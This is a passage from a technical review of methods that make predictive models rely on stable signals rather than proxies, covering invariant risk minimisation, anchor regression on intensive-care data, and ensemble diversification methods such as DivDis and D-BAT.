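*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which some features have a fixed relationship to the label and others have one that varies by environment, assuming unlimited data from each environment. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor only if there are more environments than dimensions of varying features. If hospital routine can vary in 20 independent ways, it takes 21 hospitals. With fewer, some predictor that uses only the varying features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training error than the correct one.

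Their result for nonlinear models is more pessimistic. They construct a predictor that is nearly optimal for IRM and almost identical to the correct one on the training environments, but that makes nearly the same predictions as an ordinarily trained model in sufficiently different environments. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show that IRM usually returns such a predictor. Two training environments were enough in the coloured digits experiment. *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) extended that experiment and found that IRM works better when the colour's correlation with the label differs more between training environments. Developers usually can't control how much it differs.

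Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raised a practical objection. They trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight alternatives, including IRM and group DRO, on seven image datasets. Each dataset had several environments, which they held out one at a time for testing. They also compared three ways of choosing each method's settings, such as the strength of IRM's penalty. The table shows average accuracy on the held-out environments.

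| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured digits: ordinary | Coloured digits: IRM | All datasets: ordinary | All datasets: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training environment in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| The test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. IRM did much better on the coloured digits only when the researchers chose its settings using data from the test environment, which a developer would not have before deployment. The usual way of choosing settings favours models that do well on the training environments, and those models use colour. In many of the other datasets, the environments differ in artistic style or camera location rather than in a known proxy, so the averages are weaker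 evidence about proxies than the results on the digits.

### Evidence from hospitals

Early clinical studies reached similar conclusions. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that specialised methods gave only marginal gains over ordinary training, and only when the misleading correlation was strong. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) tested models on four sources of intensive care records. Accuracy dropped when models moved between sources, and none of the specialised methods consistently beat ordinary training on pooled data.

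A larger study has since found some benefit. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, used nine databases covering 400,000 patients on three continents. They expected causal relationships, such as the effect of a drug on blood pressure, to be more stable than relationships that depend on when doctors prescribe it. Their method, anchor regression, minimises

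Σₑ [sum of squared errors in e + (γ − 1) · nₑ · (average error in e)²]

where nₑ is the number of records in database e, and errors above and below the true value cancel in the average. A γ of 1 gives ordinary least squares, and larger values penalise models that predict systematically too high or too low in some databases. If one hospital draws blood later than the others without having sicker patients, a model that relies on the hour will overestimate risk there and incur the penalty. The penalty does nothing, however, if hospitals differ only in how strongly two features are correlated and have the same averages.

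A version based on boosted trees reduced the squared error of day-ahead creatinine predictions by about 1% in four of the databases, and by about 3% in a Chinese children's hospital that differed most from the training data. In some databases, a model trained only on local records would have needed about twice as many patients to match this version as to match the ordinary model. The gains varied, and these figures use the best γ for each database. Choosing γ by holding out one training database at a time usually gave values between 1 and 4, which were too small for the most unusual hospitals. Londschien and colleagues measured accuracy rather than reliance on particular signals, so the gains might not come from relying more on physiology.

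*Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains in predicting hospital readmission across US institutions. The AUC was 0.513 for the basic model, 0.583 for IRM and 0.621 for the paper's method. But the basic model was hardly better than chance, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that careful tuning of ordinary training could remove most of the apparent advantage of other methods.

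Using differences between hospitals can help, especially at unfamiliar sites, but no method helps reliably, and local data are often better. In the study by Londschien and colleagues, the external records were as useful as data from 1,500 to 15,000 local patients for most of the larger databases, and added nothing once a hospital had data from 10,000 to 50,000 of its own patients. For predicting creatinine at the children's hospital, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients. Many datasets also don't record which environment a case came from, as *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) notes.

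### When pooling sites does not help

Data from many sites can't separate two signals that are correlated in the same way at all of them. If 100 hospitals all follow the same sampling routine, their combined records will be missing the same kinds of cases as the records of any one hospital. In the worked example, a proxy-only model with a weight of 0.99 would incur no IRM penalty at any site where the correlation is 0.99. Splitting one hospital's records at random into several "environments" fails for the same reason, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out.

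Small differences between sites help little. If the correlation is 0.99 at one hospital and 0.98 at another, pooling equal numbers of records raises the added error from using the proxy only from 0.02 to 0.03. Each hospital would need about 80,000 records for the difference between the proxy's two slopes to be twice its standard error. With correlations of 0.99 and 0.5, about 50 records each would be enough. Genetic data from several ancestries are valuable for the same reason, since linkage disequilibrium differs between ancestries.

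Pooling data can also create a proxy. Suppose 30% of the chest X-rays from one hospital show a disease, compared with 5% from another, and each hospital's scanner leaves a distinctive mark. The mark doesn't help predict the disease within either hospital, but it does in the pooled data. *When More is Less* (Compton and Zhang, 2023) combined four chest X-ray datasets in pairs and found that in 43% of settings, adding a second hospital's data lowered accuracy in the worst group across both hospitals, even though it made the training set more like the test set. Balancing the disease rates helped only sometimes.

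### Experiments

An experiment can break a correlation that is present at every site. If researchers set x2 at random in the worked example, its correlation with x1 becomes zero, and the outcome does not respond to x2. At a correlation of 0.99, 100 such records are as informative for estimating the weights as about 5,000 ordinary ones, and at 0.999 they are as informative as about 50,000. In the earlier three-gene example, a laboratory that changed gene B alone and saw no effect on the disease could rule out gene B as a cause, which it could not do with any number of ordinary records.

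Arjovsky and colleagues treat each such intervention as a new environment. They consider it valid if the outcome still depends on its direct causes in the same way. In practice, researchers must also be able to change one signal without changing the other. A treatment that suppresses one gene may alter several others in the same pathway, in which case the original ambiguity remains.

The experiment also has to match the purpose of the model. Creatinine is a good sign of kidney failure but not its cause, so raising a patient's creatinine artificially would not damage the kidneys. Someone relying on that result might discard creatinine, even though it is the signal the model is meant to use. It would be more useful to randomise the blood sampling, for instance by drawing an extra sample from randomly chosen patients at random hours. This would supply the missing records of healthy patients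 sampled at three in the morning, and the hour of those samples would not depend on how worried a doctor was.

Some decisive experiments are unethical. For example, a hospital would have to withhold intensive care at random to learn how dangerous pneumonia is for people with asthma who do not receive that care. It may still learn something from past differences in treatment between doctors or hospitals, but only if those differences were unrelated to how sick the patients were.

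## Training several different models and choosing among them

When a decisive experiment is impossible, developers can train several accurate models that rely on different signals, then use extra information to choose one. They may not need much extra information, because it only has to distinguish between models that are already trained. In the worked example, telling a model that uses the cause x1 from one that uses the proxy x2 takes about 800 of the original records. About 16 records are enough if the two features are uncorrelated, and about two if developers pick records for which the models' predictions differ by 3.

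Retraining with new seeds is an unreliable way to get different models, because the copies may all rely on the signal that is easier to learn. Researchers have therefore added terms to the training objective that penalise similarity between models.

### Penalising similar gradients

Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, compare the input gradients of two models, f and g. The small change to an input that raises g the most is a step in the direction of g's gradient. A step of size ε in that direction changes f by about ε(∇f · ∇g). If this product is zero, f ignores the change that g responds to most. Training therefore minimises

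prediction errors of all models + λ · average of cos²(∇f, ∇g) over pairs of models

where the cosine is 0 if the gradients are perpendicular (orthogonal) and 1 or −1 if they lie along the same line.

The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so a model that uses only x1 is orthogonal to one that uses only x2. Other accurate pairs are orthogonal too. In the worked example, the pair with the lowest total error is about 1.31·x1 − 0.31·x2 and 0.19·x1 + 0.81·x2. When the correlation disappears, their errors are 1.19 and 2.31. The first model is close to the intended one, but it still subtracts some of the proxy.

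Ross and colleagues used the penalty when training networks to predict deaths in intensive care. Networks trained without it associated higher creatinine with a slightly lower risk of death, which confused the clinicians who reviewed them. These networks also used blood urea nitrogen, another marker of kidney failure. With the penalty, one network associated higher creatinine with a higher risk of death, as expected, and the differences between networks helped the clinicians see that the two markers overlapped.

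The penalty improved predictions only when data were scarce. With 1,000 training records, the AUC was 0.711 with the penalty and 0.684 with retraining from new seeds. With the full dataset of over a million records, the AUC was 0.750 for both.

### Keeping gradients on realistic inputs

Orthogonality is too easy to achieve with images, because two networks can rely on different pixels of the same object. When Teney and colleagues applied the penalty by itself, many of the resulting networks responded to only one or a few pixels.

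They therefore added a second constraint, based on the fact that real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. They estimate the realistic directions of variation from unlabelled images, using either principal components or an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They then project each model's gradient onto those directions and penalise whatever is left over:

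loss = prediction error + λ₁ · cos²(∇f, ∇g) + λ₂ · ‖proj(∇f) − ∇f‖²

with each term averaged over the models or pairs of models. The last term discourages a network from responding to changes that real images rarely contain, such as one pixel changing by itself.

The main test used collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any of the four was enough to predict the label. Each of four test sets kept one picture informative and randomised the others, so a network's accuracy on a set shows whether it uses the informative picture. The table gives the accuracy of the best model on three of these sets and the average over all four.

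| Training | Digit | House number | Vehicle | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Orthogonal gradients only, 1,024 models | 99.5% | 58.1% | 63.0% | 71.9% |
| Both constraints, 8 models | 96.5% | 85.1% | 62.1% | 76.2% |
| Both constraints, then fine-tuning | 99.7% | 90.9% | 67.4% | 84.8% |
| Trained on data like each test set | 99.9% | 92.4% | 68.6% | 85.5% |

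For the fine-tuning, Teney and colleagues assign each pixel to the model that responds to it most and replace it with random values in the other models' inputs. This keeps the models different, so the researchers can drop both constraints and train each model only for accuracy.

The collage results are close to the best possible, but only if someone can pick the right model for each test set. The method also used unlabelled images that included the test images, so it had access to examples in which the four pictures are not correlated.

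A harder test used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals that a model must classify as tumour or normal. Teney and colleagues took a network that other researchers had trained, kept it fixed, and trained 12 linear classifiers on its features. At the test hospital, ordinary training reached 68.4% accuracy. The best of the 12 classifiers reached 74.6% with orthogonal gradients and 81.6% with both constraints. Fine-tuning and combining the best models raised this to 82.5%. The fixed network had therefore already learned useful features that its original last layer underused, much like the networks trained on Waterbirds.

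### Disagreeing on unlabelled data

Another approach compares predictions instead of gradients. It needs unlabelled cases from the setting where people will use the model, including some where the signals conflict. A hospital that has just changed its rota would have such records within days, before it knew which patients would become ill.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call their version DivDis. It trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads, and minimises

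prediction error of the heads + λ₁ · mutual information between their predictions + λ₂ · mismatch in label proportions

The error is computed on the labelled data and the other two terms on the unlabelled data. Mutual information is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. The last term stops a head from giving every unlabelled case the same label.

Lee and colleagues use mutual information because two heads can disagree while relying on the same features. For example, one head could reverse every prediction the other makes on the unlabelled data. The two would disagree completely, but their mutual information would be high because the first head's predictions could be worked out exactly from the other's.

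To choose a head, developers label the cases on which the heads disagree most and keep the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels, but one was enough for the images that combine a digit with a car or truck. Lee and colleagues also suggest inspecting heat maps of the image regions that each head uses, which requires no labels from the new setting.

DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy in the worst group on a version of Waterbirds in which every training image showed a bird in its usual habitat. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%. Choosing the better of two ordinary networks gave 36.0%, so the improvement depended on training the models to differ. DivDis with four labels also outperformed retraining the last layer with 128 labels, although DivDis used unlabelled images as well.

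DivDis did less well on CelebA, where its accuracy in the worst group was 55.0%. A competing method reached 81.1% when its developers used group labels to tune its settings, but only 40.6% when they tuned it for average accuracy.

D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Agree to Disagree*, trains its models one after another. The first is an ordinary model. The next also has to fit the training data, but it incurs a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled cases:

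−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for the positive label. If both give 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.20.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case with two yes-or-no features, colour and shape, that always match the label in training. If the existing model uses only colour, and the unlabelled data contain equal numbers of each combination missing from training, the new model will use only shape.

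The table shows the accuracy of the better of two D-BAT models. In the last column, the unlabelled data did not come from the test setting. For example, in the digit and vehicle task, the unlabelled images showed animals and other objects instead of cars and trucks.

| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled data from the test setting | D-BAT, unlabelled data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
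| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

D-BAT made almost no difference to a single model on photographs of household and office objects in different styles, perhaps because no strong proxy separated the styles.

### How diversification can miss the intended signal

Both methods depend on how often the signals agree in the unlabelled data. Suppose the digit and the vehicle match in half of the unlabelled images. A vehicle model then agrees with a digit model half the time, and their predictions are independent, which is ideal for DivDis. D-BAT, however, penalises the vehicle model for each agreement. If the digit and vehicle never match, the two models always disagree. That is ideal for D-BAT, but DivDis penalises it as complete dependence.

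In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) confirmed this pattern and found that accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data departed from each method's ideal. If the signals match in every unlabelled image, neither method can separate them. Developers may not know how often the signals match, because measuring this directly requires knowing both signals.

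The unlabelled data can also introduce a new shortcut. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails if telling the unlabelled cases from the training cases is easier than learning another signal. A new model could then copy the existing model's predictions on training images and reverse them on images from the new camera.

Benoit and colleagues also show that disagreement alone does not lead to a correct model. Suppose two unlabelled cases are both truly positive. One model could label them positive and negative, a second negative and positive, and a third both negative. No two of these models agree on more than one case, but none gets more than one right. Benoit and colleagues prove a general version for yes-or-no labels, in which 2N − 1 models can fit the training data and differ this much on N new cases without any beating chance. In practice, diversification works because networks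 tend to learn some patterns more readily than others, and it finds the intended signal only if that signal is one of the patterns they learn readily.

The choice of network therefore matters. On Waterbirds and the object photographs, replacing the best combination of network design and pretraining with the next best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The best combination differed between datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, predicted it poorly. The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. With one unlabelled set, D-BAT's accuracy was 89.2% using a simple network and 56.7% using ResNet-18, a standard image network. With another unlabelled set and the same training data, the accuracies were 55.4% and 77.0%.

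Training more models does not always help, even when there are more signals than models. Teney and colleagues note that two models cannot cover the four signals in their collages, and gene-expression data can support hundreds of equally accurate signatures. But when Benoit and colleagues increased the number of D-BAT models on Waterbirds from two to five, the best model's accuracy in the worst group stayed at 57.1%. DivDis did not improve either, and it got worse with many more heads. Teney and colleagues' method did benefit from extra models on the collages, but only up to about 24, roughly their estimate of how many independent ways the images vary.

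More recent methods are designed to work without special data. Rubinstein and Scimeca (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, make models disagree on hard training cases and report better accuracy on unfamiliar images after training on ImageNet. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) describes a varied ensemble that does not need labels for the subgroups it is meant to help. These methods are convenient if the training data contain some cases in which the signals conflict, but there are none to find if the signals always match.

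### What can make the choice

Teney and colleagues argue that one cannot identify the right model from accuracy on the original data without further assumptions. On Camelyon17, accuracy on slides from the training hospitals was unrelated to accuracy at either of two new hospitals. The best model for one new hospital was usually not the best for the other.

Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on the original data was a good guide for setting the strength of DivDis's penalties. This does not contradict Teney and colleagues, because it concerns how to train the heads. Choosing between the trained heads still required labels from the new setting or a person who knew which part of the image mattered.

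A small number of labels may be enough to choose among the models. When Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the slides from the test hospital, fewer than 1,000 images, the models' accuracy on those images correlated at 0.9987 with their accuracy on the rest.

The number of labels needed to choose between models depends on how clearly the models differ. If two models make opposite yes-or-no predictions, each label matches one of them. If the intended model is right in 90% of these disputed cases, a majority of five labels will favour it 99% of the time. If it is right in only 60%, about 65 labels are needed for the majority to favour it 95% of the time. Medical outcomes are often this noisy, since many high-risk patients stay well.

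Choosing from a longer list of candidates also requires more labels. A model that guesses at random has a 0.2% chance of getting at least 14 of 16 labels right, so among 1,000 such models about two would do so. Someone choosing from the 1,000 eye-pressure scores would therefore need a much larger sample than someone choosing between two heads.

The labels must also come from a setting in which the signals diverge. Otherwise, as *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves, even unlimited data may not reveal which signal is stable. Computing power can also be a limit. In the paper's artificial problems, an exhaustive search found the right features with far fewer records than the best fast method needed, but such searches quickly become impractical as the number of features grows.

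Experts can also choose among the models, though the clinicians who compared models for prostate cancer showed no overall preference for the one that followed medical knowledge. An image model is easier to judge when its heat map highlights the background instead of the bird. To choose between models that rely on different correlated blood markers, an expert would need to know which marker is more likely to keep its relationship with the disease.

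### Choosing or averaging

Developers who can't tell which model is right could average them all. Averaging makes the result more reproducible but mixes the intended signal with the proxy. In the worked example, the average of the x1 and x2 models has an error of about 1.50 after the correlation disappears, compared with 1.00 for the x1 model and 2.98 for the x2 model.

Averaging is therefore safer than picking one of the two at random, which gives an expected error of 1.99. Choosing one model is better on average only if the developer has at least a 75% chance of picking the x1 model. A few well-chosen labels can easily give the developer that much confidence, but a test on the original data may not.

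Pagliardini and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. On Camelyon17, the better of two D-BAT models reached 93.1%, while averaging the two gave 91.9%. On Waterbirds, the figures were 88.7% and 87.5%. On the object photographs, where a proxy seemed to matter less, averaging was better, at 52.7% compared with 51.1% for the better single model.

Models can also correct one another during training. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) describes an experiment on photographs with a colour tint that predicted the label only in the training set. One model was built to use texture. The other was built to use shape, so it could not easily detect the tint. Each model labelled new, untinted photographs for the other to learn from. This improved the texture model by 42% compared with learning from its own labels, whereas averaging separately trained models did not help. The method still relied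 on expert knowledge, because the developers had to know of a kind of model that would not pick up the tint.

### Referring disputed cases to a person

Hospitals that refer a case to a doctor when their models disagree could use models trained to differ from one another. In *Agree to Disagree*, an ordinary ensemble trained on five kinds of object was often over 90% confident about images of unfamiliar objects. An ensemble trained with D-BAT, the paper's method for making models differ, was usually less than 70% confident about those images, and its accuracy on familiar objects was only slightly lower than the ordinary ensemble's.

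Disagreement between models can help researchers decide which experiments to skip. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) tested this on predictions of enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity. Skipping the 20% of candidates on which the models disagreed most raised the success rate of the remaining experiments by 10.7% compared with skipping those with the least confident predictions.

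Disagreement between models could also show that a hospital's routine has changed. The two kidney models described earlier, one based on blood values and the other on timing, disagree on about 2% of patients. This would rise to 18% if a new rota removed the correlation between blood values and timing. The hospital would notice the increase before it knew any patient's outcome, but its doctors would have nine times as many cases to review.

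This warning works only if at least one model does not use the proxy, because models that all rely on timing can make the same mistakes, as the chest X-ray networks did. Lockfisch and colleagues cite earlier work showing that two networks trained with different seeds disagree about as often as either is wrong, provided that the group's confidence matches its accuracy. That condition can fail when a proxy breaks, so low disagreement between retrained copies is no evidence that they will work after a change in routine. In their own experiments, a larger network turned some unanimous mistakes into disagreements that a doctor could review, but also made some previously unanimous correct diagnoses unstable.

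The hospital can later use the outcomes of referred patients to help choose a model, because the models' predictions conflict for these patients. But if treatment keeps most of them from becoming ill, the model that correctly identified them as high-risk will seem to have raised false alarms.
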